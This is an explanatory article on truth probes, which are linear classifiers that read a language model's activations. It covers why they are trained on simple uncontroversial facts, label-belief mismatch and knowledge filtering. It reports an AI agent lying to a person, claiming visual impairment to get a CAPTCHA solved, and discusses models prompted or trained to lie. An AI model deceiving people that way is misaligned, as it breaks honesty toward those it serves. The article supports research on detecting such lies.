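# Training truth probes only on simple, uncontroversial facts

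## What is a truth probe, and what does it learn from?

A truth probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activity to predict whether a statement the model is processing is true. The probe is separate from the model and far simpler, and training it doesn't change the model. Many truth probes learn only from simple statements whose truth or falsity nobody disputes, such as "The city of Paris is in France" (true) or "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" (false).

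Researchers want truth probes because a model's output is poor evidence of the information the model holds. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, cite a case documented by OpenAI in which an agent built on GPT-4 needed a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and told that person it was visually impaired. The agent's private notes contained the plan to make up an excuse. Such notes are not always available, and asking the model directly is not conclusive, because a model can produce a reasonable-sounding report of its beliefs without decoding any internal record of them (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023, *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*).

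### From text to activations

A language model takes a piece of text and estimates what comes next. It first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, each of which recomputes every token's list from its current list and the lists of the tokens before it. The list that a model computes at one layer for one piece of text is called an activation. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the main model studied in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026), has 32 layers, and each activation is 4,096 numbers long.

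Each token has its own list, so a researcher has to choose which one to read. Information flows only forward through the text. In "The earth is round", the list for "The" can't contain anything about "round", while the list for the last token can draw on the whole sentence. Most truth probes therefore read the final token, often the full stop. Marks and Tegmark tested this choice by giving LLaMA-2-13B a prompt that ended with the false claim that Chicago is in Canada. They then replaced its activations, one position and layer at a time, with those from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". Some of these swaps pushed the model towards answering "TRUE", including those at the end of the statement and at its full stop. Researchers also have to find the best layer by testing. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports that probes were most accurate in the middle layers of every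 model it covers.

To build a probe, the researcher runs a set of true and false statements through the model, saves one activation for each, and labels it "true" or "false". The probe receives only these activations as input, not the text. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare this to inferring from a brain scan alone whether someone contemplating a claim believes it.

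### Fitting a linear probe

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the linear probe as a tool for studying what the layers of a neural network do. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. An activation can be seen as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The weights define a direction in that space, and the score measures how far along that direction the point lies. If the probe was trained on true and false statements, the direction is called the truth direction.

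The simplest way to find one is the difference-in-means probe, which Marks and Tegmark call mass-mean probing. Average the activations of the true statements to get μ⁺, average those of the false statements to get μ⁻, and subtract:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

score(x) = θ · x

The dot is the inner product, which multiplies each number in θ by the matching number in x and adds the results. Classifying a statement as true or false also requires a threshold. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), which applies the method to medical questions, sets the threshold midway between the average score of the true statements and that of the false ones.

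Suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that an activation had only two numbers, and that four statements produced the following invented values.

| Statement | Label | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | (3, 2) | 14 |
| Hanoi is in Vietnam | true | (5, 4) | 24 |
| Baghdad is in China | false | (1, 3) | 7 |
| Denver is in Vietnam | false | (−1, 1) | −3 |

The mean of the two true activations is (4, 3) and the mean of the two false ones is (0, 2), so the truth direction is the difference, (4, 1). The score for Paris is 4 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 14, and the other scores follow the same way. True statements average 19 and false ones 2, so the threshold is the midpoint, 10.5. If "Tokyo is in Japan" produces the activation (4, 1), its score is 17 and the probe classifies it as true.

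Logistic regression, the other common method, also produces a weighted sum. It turns each score z into a probability with the function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), compares that probability with the label (1 for true, 0 for false), and adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the total mismatch. Statements far on the correct side of the boundary add almost nothing to the mismatch, so those near the boundary have the most influence on the direction. The difference of means instead counts all true statements equally, and all false statements equally.

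The two methods can produce different probes even from four points. When a straight line can separate the two groups, logistic regression without a penalty on large weights moves towards the line that leaves the widest gap between them. Here that gives the direction (2, −1), with scores of 4 and 6 for the true statements, −1 and −3 for the false ones, and a boundary at 1.5. Both probes classify all four statements correctly, but they give the activation's second number weights of opposite sign. A new statement with the activation (2, 4) would score 12 on the difference-in-means probe, above its threshold, and 0 on the logistic probe, below its threshold. The first probe would therefore label it true and the second false, and the four labelled statements don't determine which label is right.

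Marks and Tegmark suspect that logistic regression can miss the direction a model uses to represent truth. If another property varies in the data and its direction is not at right angles to the truth direction, logistic regression tilts the probe to cancel the interference. They tested this by adding each probe's direction to a model's activations for false statements about Spanish words and measuring how far the model moved towards "TRUE". On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model labels false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. With directions learned from city statements, difference-in-means scored 0.77 in LLaMA-2-13B and logistic regression scored 0.13. In the larger LLaMA-2-70B, they scored 0.58 and 0.55. Both methods classified statements about equally well on both models, so a probe's accuracy is a weak guide to whether the model relies on the direction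 the probe found.

### Measuring a probe with AUROC

Unlike accuracy, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on where the threshold is set. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Suppose a probe gives three true statements scores of 20, 14 and 6, and three false statements scores of 9, 2 and −3. The true statement scores higher in eight of the nine true–false pairs, all except 6 and 9, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A tie would count as half a pair. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

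AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Adding 100 to all six scores would leave it at 0.89, but a probe with its threshold at 10.5 would then classify every statement as true. A high AUROC on a new dataset therefore means that the probe ranks those statements well, though its old threshold may be useless for classifying them.

An AUROC near 0 means that the probe ranks nearly every false statement above nearly every true one, which takes as much information as ranking them correctly. Poulis and colleagues saw this in some early layers when they applied probes trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" to sentences with "not". AUROC always measures agreement with some answer key, and a language model's answers can be compared with more than one. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer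 wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, then computed AUROC only over questions on which the correct answer and Bob's answer differ. A probe scores 1 on this test if it follows the correct answers and 0 if it follows Bob's.

### Truth, label, belief and assertion

The sentence "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is false whatever anyone writes about it, because the capital is Canberra. The sentence's label is the "true" or "false" that the makers of a dataset assign to it. The model's belief is what the model treats as true according to a stated test, and using the word "belief" does not imply that the model is conscious. The model's assertion is what it tells its user.

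Levinstein and Herrmann stress that a probe learns to predict the labels it is trained on, not truth values, and that the two match only where the labels are right. People decide the labels, and some are open to doubt. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell made a collection of scientific statements for an early truth probe, and it includes the sentence that humans have five senses. Levinstein and Herrmann say this is not unambiguously true (balance, for one, is missing). Marks and Tegmark's list marks "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine" as true, which is the position of most governments, although Russia has controlled the city since 2014.

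Researchers cannot look up what a model believes, so they have to test for it. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define a model's belief as the answer it gives when under no pressure to lie, provided that answer is consistent with its responses to related questions. They ask the model each question three times in neutral terms, add two indirect questions where the answer is binary, and record "no belief" if the replies conflict. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) use a less demanding test for part of their work, counting one correct answer to a neutral prompt as evidence of belief.

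These tests rely on behaviour. Herrmann and Levinstein look for belief inside the model, and ask that an internal representation of truth also help determine the output. Levinstein and Herrmann's earlier paper explains by analogy why a successful probe is not enough. Suppose someone forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and reversing his predictions. The forecasts are accurate and rest entirely on what the uncle says, but they are not his opinions, and he does not invest by them. A probe could likewise extract correct verdicts from a model's activations even if those verdicts don't help determine the model's output.

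Separating these four things makes it easy to distinguish an error, a lie and a wrong label. Every example in the table uses the sentence about Sydney.

| Case | Truth | Label | Model's belief | Model's assertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, correct answer | false | false | false | "Sydney is not the capital" |
| Error | false | false | true | "Sydney is the capital" |
| Lie | false | false | false | "Sydney is the capital" |
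| Wrong label | false | true | false | "Sydney is not the capital" |

The error and the lie produce the same words and differ only in what the model believes. In the wrong-label case, the model has neither erred nor lied, but a probe that tracked its belief perfectly would still be scored as incorrect because the label is wrong.

The philosopher Don Fallis gives a useful definition of "lie" in *What is Lying?* (2009). He holds that you lie when you assert something you believe to be false. To assert something, in his sense, is to say it while believing that an ordinary rule of conversation is in force: "Do not say what you believe to be false". A party guest who tells a stranger in earnest that he is the Prince of Denmark is lying. An actor who speaks the same line on stage is not lying, and neither is someone who winks while saying it. A lie can also turn out to be true. In a story by Sartre,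 a prisoner tells the authorities that a wanted man is hiding in a cemetery. The prisoner believes the man is elsewhere, but he turns out to be there. Fallis still counts this as a lie because the prisoner believed his statement was false.

Philosophers disagree about how to define lying. The most widely accepted definition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, adds that the speaker intends someone to believe the statement, and Ren and colleagues include that intention in their definition for language models. Fallis objects that a student who denies plagiarism to a dean, knowing the dean is already certain of it, is lying without expecting to deceive anyone. The part about conversational rules is weaker. Fallis (2012), in *Lying as a violation of Grice's first maxim of quality*, concedes that young children can lie without believing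 that any such rule is in force. These disputes don't affect the core of the definition, asserting what one believes to be false, which is the part that a probe could bear on.

The definition excludes many language model outputs that look like lies. A model is not lying when it writes a villain's lines in a play, or when it says "Paris is in Egypt" because a user asked for a wrong answer. Cooney and colleagues add a harder case, a model that researchers have trained to claim that the sky is green. That model lies only if it still believes otherwise. The training may have changed its belief, or may have taught it to repeat the claim automatically with no belief behind it, and the output would be the same either way.

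On very easy facts, these distinctions normally make no difference, as long as the model answers honestly. For example, Paris is in France, the dataset's creators label that sentence "true", and a capable model gives the same answer however the question is phrased and tells the user the same thing. A probe that tracked any one of these four would score the same on this sentence as a probe that tracked any other.

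## Why restrict the statements to simple, uncontroversial facts?

A probe can fail on a statement because the model doesn't know the answer or because the label is wrong. Both are unlikely when the statements are simple, uncontroversial facts. If a probe classifies "The city of Baghdad is in China" as true, the fault almost certainly lies with the probe or with how the model represents truth, which are what the researcher wants to study.

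### Where the practice came from

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, needed statements that were clearly labeled true or false and based on information in the model's training data. They also wanted several separate topics, so that they could train a classifier on some and test it on another. No existing dataset met these needs. FEVER, an automated fact-checking dataset, pairs each claim with a passage that may support or refute it, and lacks simple sentences that are clearly true or false on their own.

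They therefore wrote 6,084 sentences about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For each of the first five topics, they started from a table. The row for hydrogen gave "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and a value from another row gave the false version, "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". For scientific facts, they asked ChatGPT for facts well known to humans, then for the opposite of each. They had two people check the results and removed 48 facts that at least one checker questioned.

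The restriction was there from the start, but it was loose, because a fact can appear in a model's training data without the model having learned it. Azaria and Mitchell applied a small neural network, not a linear probe, to OPT-6.7b, an early open model from Facebook. In the layer that did best overall, this classifier was 81% accurate on cities but only 62% on chemical elements and 61% on animals, where guessing would give 50%. The element sentences included "Indium is in the Lanthanide group" (false). The low scores could mean that the model hadn't learned the facts or that the classifier failed to detect what it had learned. The model's own true-or-false answers couldn't settle this, because they were never more than 57% accurate on any topic, after three or five worked examples.

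Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the method on a larger model, LLaMA-30b, and tested it on sentences containing "not", such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". In the fourth layer from the end, a probe trained on the other topics scored 82% on ordinary scientific facts and 37% on negated ones. Adding the ordinary scientific facts and 550 negated sentences about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 57%.

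A score of 37% is worse than guessing, so the probe had detected a real feature of the activations, but on negated sentences that feature tended to correlate with falsehood. Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to an image classifier trained on pictures where cows are always on grass and camels always on sand, which may label a cow on sand a camel.

Levinstein and Herrmann also thought the problem was more fundamental than negation. To train a probe on labelled data, researchers need sentences whose truth the model is in a position to know and that people can label without ambiguity. Levinstein and Herrmann consider the second requirement harder to meet, and it rules out sentences like "France is hexagonal". They saw the need for labelled sentences as a handicap, because truth probes are meant for sentences whose truth people don't know, and nobody can train or check a probe on those.

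Marks and Tegmark wanted to find out whether a model has a single representation of truth that covers different topics and sentence forms. How well the model judges difficult claims is a separate question, so they used only statements that their models were very likely to understand. Similarly, an optician's chart shows single letters so that a patient's mistakes reflect eyesight rather than vocabulary.

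### What Marks and Tegmark count as truth

The study uses "truth" to mean factuality, or whether a declarative factual statement such as "Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four" is true or false. It excludes some related notions that other work on truthfulness had mixed with factuality.

Marks and Tegmark don't assign a truth value to a question followed by its correct answer, such as "What country is Paris in? France". A probe trained on such pairs could learn whether an answer fits its question, which is not quite the same as whether a statement is true. They also exclude dishonest expressions of opinion. Someone who hates a plan and says "I like that plan" is being deceptive, but the sentence is about the speaker's attitude, so its label can't be looked up in an atlas or dictionary. If a user asks for a wrong answer and the model gives one, the model has complied, but Marks and Tegmark would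 still label the statement false.

The definition is narrow, and within it they make no attempt to separate true statements from widely believed ones, a limitation they acknowledge.

### How they kept the statements simple

For the city statements, Marks and Tegmark started with a worldwide list of places and kept cities with more than 500,000 people in widely recognised countries. They dropped any city that shared its name with another on the list, because "The city of Hyderabad is in Pakistan" is true of one Hyderabad and false of the other. They also dropped city-states, where the city and the country are the same place.

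Marks and Tegmark also drew each false country in proportion to how often it appeared in the true sentences. Suppose, with invented figures, that a quarter of the cities were in China and the rest were spread evenly over 99 other countries. If the false countries were picked uniformly at random, 25% of true sentences would end in "China", but under 1% of false ones would. About 97% of the sentences ending in "China" would then be true, and a probe could exploit that without representing truth. Drawing the false countries in proportion lowers that 97% to 57% in this example.

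Cleaning the Spanish vocabulary set took judgement, so Marks, who speaks Spanish, went through it by hand and deleted words that had several reasonable translations or were otherwise ambiguous. That left 354 statements, such as "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'" (false, since it means "chair"). The number sets compare written-out numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine, excluding multiples of ten.

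Simple facts can be stated in more than one kind of sentence. Marks and Tegmark added "not" to the city and Spanish statements, and joined pairs of city statements with "and" or "or". For the "and" sentences, they made each half true independently with probability 1/√2 (about 0.71), so that both halves are true half the time and the set stays balanced between true and false sentences.

The negated sentences also help separate truth from probability. A language model estimates which text is likely, so a probe might detect likely sentences instead of true ones. For the plain city statements, truth correlated at 0.85 with the probability LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the sentence. With "not" added, the correlation was −0.63. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model assigned "France" the highest probability of any country, which would make the sentence false.

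For comparison, Marks and Tegmark also tested probes on sets they had not curated in this way. One was CommonClaim, a collection of sentences written by GPT-3 and labelled by people. They kept only sentences on which the labellers had agreed, but agreement between labellers doesn't make a sentence clear. Here is one statement of each kind:

| | Statement | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Curated | The city of Baghdad is in China. | false |
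| Uncurated | Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable. | true |

The sentence about Baghdad can be checked on a map. The label on the tomato sentence is right in botany but wrong in cooking, so a model may contradict it without lacking any information about tomatoes. Curation can still miss disputed statements. The city list includes Sevastopol because none of its filters checks for disputed territory.

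### What mismatched labels do to a probe

The two requirements, a correct label and a correct model belief, can be combined into one number, e, the share of statements on which the model's belief differs from the label. A probe that read the model's beliefs perfectly would agree with the labels on 1 − e of the statements. If e is 0.2, it would score 80%. A probe that scored 90% on the same statements would have to be using something other than the model's beliefs.

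The trouble is that an imperfect probe could also score 80%. Suppose a probe misreads the model's belief on a share p of statements, and that these errors are unrelated to the mismatches. Its reading matches the label when both belief and reading are right, or when the two errors cancel out:

accuracy = (1 − e)(1 − p) + ep

A probe scores 80% if it is perfect and e is 0.2, if it misreads 20% of the model's beliefs and e is 0, or if it misreads 12.5% of them and e is 0.1, so we can't tell from the score alone which case we have. When e is close to 0, the formula is approximately 1 − p, and the score measures how accurately the probe reads the model's beliefs. This arithmetic underlies Marks and Tegmark's wish to study representations separately from what a model is able to know.

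*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2025) provides figures that give a rough idea of e. Models judged statements "True" or "False" under a neutral instruction. Some were plain curated statements, largely from the sets described above, and others came from CounterFact, a collection of more obscure facts such as "Olaus Rudbeck spoke the language Swedish".

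| Statements | Llama-3.1-8B agrees with label | Llama-3.1-70B agrees with label |
|---|---|---|
| Curated, plain | 97.3% | 98.2% |
| Curated, joined with "or" | 53.1% | 89.9% |
| CounterFact | 74.9% | 88.6% |
| CommonClaim | 76.3% | 78.3% |

If these answers reflect belief, e is about 0.03 for the smaller model on plain curated facts and about 0.25 on the two uncurated sets. With the larger model, e halves on CounterFact and hardly changes on CommonClaim. We would expect this if the smaller model often lacked the facts needed for CounterFact, while many CommonClaim labels were open to argument. More knowledge wouldn't settle a dispute such as whether a tomato is a vegetable. The "or" sentences show that a statement built from easy facts can still be hard, since the smaller model was accurate on the separate facts but did little better than guessing on the combined statements.

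So far this concerns testing. Mismatches also affect training, and there the result depends on which statements are mismatched. Take the difference-in-means probe. Let ν⁺ be the average activation of the statements that the model believes, and ν⁻ the average for those it disbelieves. Suppose that half the statements have the label "true", and that the mismatches fall at random, with the same share e under each label. The average for statements labelled true is then a blend:

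μ⁺ = (1 − e)ν⁺ + eν⁻

μ⁻ = eν⁺ + (1 − e)ν⁻

Subtracting gives the probe's direction:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻ = (1 − 2e)(ν⁺ − ν⁻)

The vector is multiplied by 1 − 2e, so for e below 0.5 it gets shorter but points the same way. In the previous section's example, the averages were (4, 3) and (0, 2), and their difference was (4, 1). If a quarter of the labels don't match the model's belief, the averages become (3, 2.75) and (1, 2.25), and their difference is (2, 0.5), half of (4, 1). The midpoint between the averages is still (2, 2.5), so the probe would classify every statement the same way as before. At e = 0.5 the vector is zero, and above that it points the opposite way.

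The factor 1 − 2e is also the correlation between label and belief in this setting. Statisticians call this kind of weakening attenuation, following Charles Spearman's 1904 work on how measurement error shrinks an observed correlation. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) applies the same idea to small language models.

The averages come from a limited number of statements, so they contain noise that does not shrink with the signal. To find the direction equally well, a researcher needs roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many statements, or four times as many when e is 0.25, which is inconvenient but feasible. Logistic regression has no such simple formula, because a mismatched statement tends to lie on the wrong side of the boundary, where statements have the most influence on the weights.

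Real mismatches are seldom random. Imagine a dataset whose false statements include many popular misconceptions that the model has absorbed. These statements have something in common besides the model's belief in them, perhaps that they are familiar sayings, and their activations may reflect it. Write d⁻ for the average shift this causes in the mismatched statements labelled false, and d⁺ for any such shift in those labelled true. The direction becomes:

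θ = (1 − 2e)(ν⁺ − ν⁻) + e(d⁺ − d⁻)

If the two shifts are equal, they cancel out, as could happen if the mismatched statements under both labels were just obscure. Otherwise the direction tilts. In the same example with e = 0.25, suppose that being a familiar saying adds 4 to the second number of an activation, so that d⁻ is (0, 4) and d⁺ is zero. The direction then becomes (2, −0.5) instead of (2, 0.5), so the weight on the second number changes sign. The original probe gives a new statement with the activation (2, 4) a score of 12 against a threshold of 10.5 and classifies it as true. The tilted probe gives it a score of 2 against a threshold of 2.5 and classifies it as false. Collecting more data of the same kind would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong direction.

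Systematic mismatches are therefore a strong reason to restrict training to easy facts, while random ones are a weak reason because more data makes up for them. Easy facts are also a good choice for testing, because even random mismatches lower the score of a perfect probe. For disputed claims, e has no fixed value until somebody chooses the labels, and after that it partly measures whether the model agrees with that person.

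The calculation does not account for confounds. Even when e is zero, a probe can go wrong if some confound matches both the labels and the model's beliefs throughout the training data. The negation failure reported by Levinstein and Herrmann looks like a case of this. A model that has learned that the earth orbits the sun can usually handle "not", and the smaller Llama model agreed with the labels on 93.6% of the negated statements that Long and colleagues gave it. Easier facts would not have fixed the probe, but more varied sentences helped. Marks and Tegmark found that adding negated city statements to the training data improved accuracy on other negated statements.

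### How the description became standard

In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) addressed the negation problem by training their probe on simple statements both with and without "not". They assembled six sets from the earlier work. Fu, Li and colleagues (2025) reuse these sets in *Pruning Weights but Not Truth* and describe all but the scientific facts as "simple, uncontroversial and unambiguous". Marks and Tegmark listed their criterion under a heading with nearly the same wording.

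| Set | Statements | Original source | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 1,496 | Marks and Tegmark | The city of Bhopal is in India. (true) |
| Spanish words | 354 | Marks and Tegmark | The Spanish word 'uno' means 'one'. (true) |
| Element symbols | 186 | Azaria and Mitchell | Indium has the symbol As. (false) |
| Animal classes | 164 | Azaria and Mitchell | The giant anteater is a fish. (false) |
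| Inventors' countries | 406 | Azaria and Mitchell | Galileo Galilei lived in Italy. (true) |
| Scientific facts | 561 | Azaria and Mitchell | The moon orbits around the Earth. (true) |

The sets taken from Azaria and Mitchell are smaller than the originals. For example, only 186 of their 930 sentences about elements remain, all about symbols, without the ones on atomic numbers, groups and states of matter. This makes the wording uniform and removes some of the harder chemistry.

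The description fits some of the sets better than others. Italy was not a state in Galileo's lifetime, so the label on the sentence about him depends on reading "Italy" as a region. The sets also differ in difficulty. Fu and colleagues used logistic regression on LLaMA-2-13B-chat and measured 99.5% accuracy on cities and 90.5% on inventors. The home countries of minor inventors are less widely known than the locations of large cities, so some of that gap may come from the model rather than the probe.

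Marks and Tegmark chose facts that their own models had very likely learned, but later researchers have also used these facts on altered models, which may have lost some of them. Fu and colleagues study pruning, which sets a share of a model's weights to zero to reduce the computation needed to run it. After they removed half the weights of LLaMA-2-13B-chat with a standard method, accuracy on the city statements fell from 99.5% to 84.4%. The pruning may have damaged the model's representation of truth, or it may have erased some of the geography the model had learned. In the second case, e is no longer close to zero.

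*Quantized but Deceptive?* (Fu, Long and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper by some of the same researchers, uses the curated sets on models whose weights are stored at lower precision. It keeps CommonClaim as a separate test and calls CommonClaim's statements "ambiguous, malformed, or controversial", nearly the opposite of the description of the curated sets.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, object to assuming that human labels reliably reflect what a model knows. A person can check a map and label "The city of Bissau is in Congo" false, they point out, but the model may never have come across Bissau. They argue that probes trained without allowing for this learn the researchers' labelling choices. They still built their own curated datasets, to control where the statements came from and to reduce the risk that models had seen the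 test data in training. One of their true statements, "PR-104 is indicated for the treatment of tumors," has a short, fixed form and a definite label, but it isn't safe to assume that a given model knows it.

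## How do researchers know that the model knows these facts?

Restricting a dataset to easy facts helps only if the model knows them, so that e, the share of statements on which its belief differs from the label, is close to zero. Researchers cannot measure e directly. They either assume that the facts are so well known that the model must have learned them, or question the model and drop the facts it gets wrong.

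### Presuming knowledge from popularity

The simplest method is to choose facts that appear in print so often that they must be in any model's training data. Marks and Tegmark set a minimum city size for this reason. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) studied words like "probably" in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, and wanted statements that both people and models would recognise. They took 30 questions from the "easy" level of a trivia collection and turned each into a true statement and a false one. However, "easy" here means easy for people, and a fact that most people know may still be rare in a model's training data.

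Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, measured how well popularity predicts knowledge. They collected 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and used page views as the measure of popularity. In their terms, a model encodes a fact if it can usually supply it when given the passage that originally led up to it. It knows the fact only if it usually answers each of four separate questions correctly, two that follow the order of the original text and two that reverse it ("Where did Oasis play their first gig?" and "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?"). "Usually" means in more than half of its gradable answers, out of eight attempts. These are the results for Gemini-3-Pro, answering without step-by-step reasoning:

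| | Most-viewed fifth of pages | Least-viewed fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Facts encoded | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Encoded facts that the model also knows | 84.6% | 63.3% |

A large recent model usually stores even obscure facts, but a fact's popularity strongly affects whether the model can produce it on request. The facts tested are harder than "Paris is in France", because the selection excluded trivial and guessable ones. Presuming that a model knows the facts is riskier for small models. The 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 failed to encode 85% of them and the 27-billion-parameter version failed to encode 23%, and much of the research on truth probes uses models in or near that size range.

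The statements used to train a truth probe already contain the answer, so the model only has to recognise whether it is right, not produce it. Calderon and colleagues found that models did worse on reversed questions than on direct ones when they had to supply the answer, but about as well or better when they could pick it from a list. A model that fails an open question may therefore still be able to judge the corresponding statement.

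### Asking the model

Cooney and colleagues test each model they study on questions from TriviaQA, a large trivia dataset. They first use Claude Opus 4.6 to remove questions whose listed answer is wrong or is not the only correct one. To check what the model believes, they then ask it the remaining questions under a neutral prompt and keep those it answers correctly. For each question they keep, they create one sample with a system prompt that encourages honesty and one with a system prompt that encourages lying.

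von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, ask more than once. They study models playing characters who deny basic facts, such as a conspiracy theorist, and they define a lie as a statement that contradicts the model's "default belief". By this they mean the position that its ordinary assistant persona consistently expresses when it has no incentive to lie. To find it, they tell the model that it is a helpful assistant and sample five answers to each question, such as "Was the 1969 Moon landing staged on a film set?" They set the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, to 1, so that the model draws its words according to its own probabilities. They discard questions on which the assistant disagrees with the facts, because they want to test whether lie detectors can recover knowledge that the model demonstrably has. One of them also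 checked by hand that the labels were right and that the assistant's answers were correct. About 1,500 questions remained.

Asking each question several times helps to remove questions that the model answers inconsistently. If the model answers a question correctly with probability p, that question passes a single-sample check with probability p, but passes with probability p⁵ if all five samples must be correct.

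| Chance of a correct answer | Passes one sample | Passes five samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 3% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 59% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 95% |

A strict test of what the model knows excludes many questions that it gets right nine times out of ten. This matters little for training a probe, since easy facts are plentiful.

A model that answers "no" to everything will pass every question whose correct answer is "no", however often researchers ask it. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad saw milder versions of this habit when they gave models statements as multiple-choice questions. The models tended to overuse one label, which for Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct was "false". Balancing the yes and no answers, as von Klinski and colleagues aimed to do, exposes such a habit, but a model that always answers "no" still passes half the questions. An open question like "Which country is Bissau in?" is much harder to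 answer correctly by habit or luck.

### Grading how well a model knows a fact

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, divide a model's knowledge of facts into four grades instead of using a pass-or-fail filter. They tested PaLM 2-S, a Google model that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, so they showed it four worked examples before each question. They repeated every question with ten different sets of examples, and for each set they recorded one greedy answer, generated by choosing the most likely token at every step, and 16 answers sampled at a temperature of 0.5.

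| Grade | Test | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Greedy answer always correct | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| MaybeKnown | Greedy answer sometimes correct | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| WeaklyKnown | Greedy answer never correct, but a sampled one sometimes is | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) |
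| Unknown | No correct answer | 36% | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

The grades predict later behaviour. After the researchers trained the model on a natural mixture of such questions, it correctly answered 98% of the HighlyKnown test questions, 68% of the MaybeKnown, 14% of the WeaklyKnown and 2% of the Unknown. A filter that checks one greedy answer would admit all the HighlyKnown facts and some of the MaybeKnown ones, where the model's answer depends on which examples precede the question. Of the four grades, HighlyKnown is the closest to what the makers of simple-fact datasets have in mind.

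The label "unknown" is less reliable. There are places called Benedict in Maryland, Nebraska and North Dakota as well as in Hubbard County, Minnesota, so the model may have failed that question because the question was ambiguous. A model can also encode an answer that it fails to produce. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used a linear probe to rank the answers, adding the correct one if the model had never given it. On 9% of the questions, the model never produced the correct answer in 1,000 attempts, but the probe ranked it above every wrong one.

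They conclude that models have hidden knowledge, but their evidence is a probe's ranking, so it can't independently confirm that probes detect knowledge correctly. They trained the probe mostly on questions that the model's greedy answer got right, so that the activations would be likely to contain the information the probe was meant to find. The study therefore relied on questioning to choose most of the probe's training data, even though it was looking for knowledge that questioning misses.

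A grade applies only to the model that was tested, because further training can make a model lose facts. In the 2024 experiment, PaLM 2-S answered only 56% of the HighlyKnown test questions correctly after 50 passes through a set of Unknown facts. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), which uses the same grades, reports a smaller loss of roughly 13 percentage points on HighlyKnown facts after ordinary fine-tuning. Researchers who train a model to lie and then probe it need to recheck its knowledge after the training.

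### Whose knowledge do the labels record?

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's objection to human labels is, in effect, that every dataset has a second, hidden set of labels, which reflect how the model would sort the statements given what it has learned. Training data is often secret, and there is no simple way to verify what a model retained from it.

The model's set can also contain a third label. If K is everything the model has learned, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad count a statement as true for the model when K gives it enough support, and as false when K gives its negation enough support:

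- true: P(statement | K) ≥ ζ
- false: P(negation | K) ≥ ξ
- neither: both probabilities fall below their thresholds

A model whose training data never mentioned Bissau might give their sentence "The city of Bissau is in Congo" a probability of 0.2 and its negation 0.8 (these figures are invented), because there are many other countries. If both thresholds are 0.9, the statement is neither true nor false for this model, but the dataset labels it "false" because Bissau is in Guinea-Bissau. A probe trained on many such statements has to fit a distinction that the model does not make, and may do so using something other than the model's knowledge.

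Filtering out statements that the model gets wrong partly addresses this objection. If researchers ask the model which country Bissau is in, it will probably fail and they will drop the statement. A yes-or-no question is a weaker test. Suppose they ask whether Bissau is in Congo, and the same model gives "no" a probability of 0.8. It would always say "no" under greedy decoding, and would get all five sampled answers right about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), without knowing where Bissau is.

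### What a filter removes

A filter that keeps only correct answers also discards every statement the model is known to be mistaken about. If the model's belief is correct on 90 of 100 statements and wrong on the other 10, a probe that followed the truth would match all 100 labels, and a probe that followed the model's belief would match 90. Once researchers filter out the 10 mistakes, both probes score 100%, and researchers can no longer tell them apart.

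This filter is reasonable for lie detection, because a lie requires a belief and the filter selects statements on which the model has one. But a probe that scores well on the filtered facts could be detecting either truth or belief. The difference matters to anyone who wants to use a probe to catch a model's honest mistakes, because a probe that detects belief would label them true.

### When outputs and probes disagree

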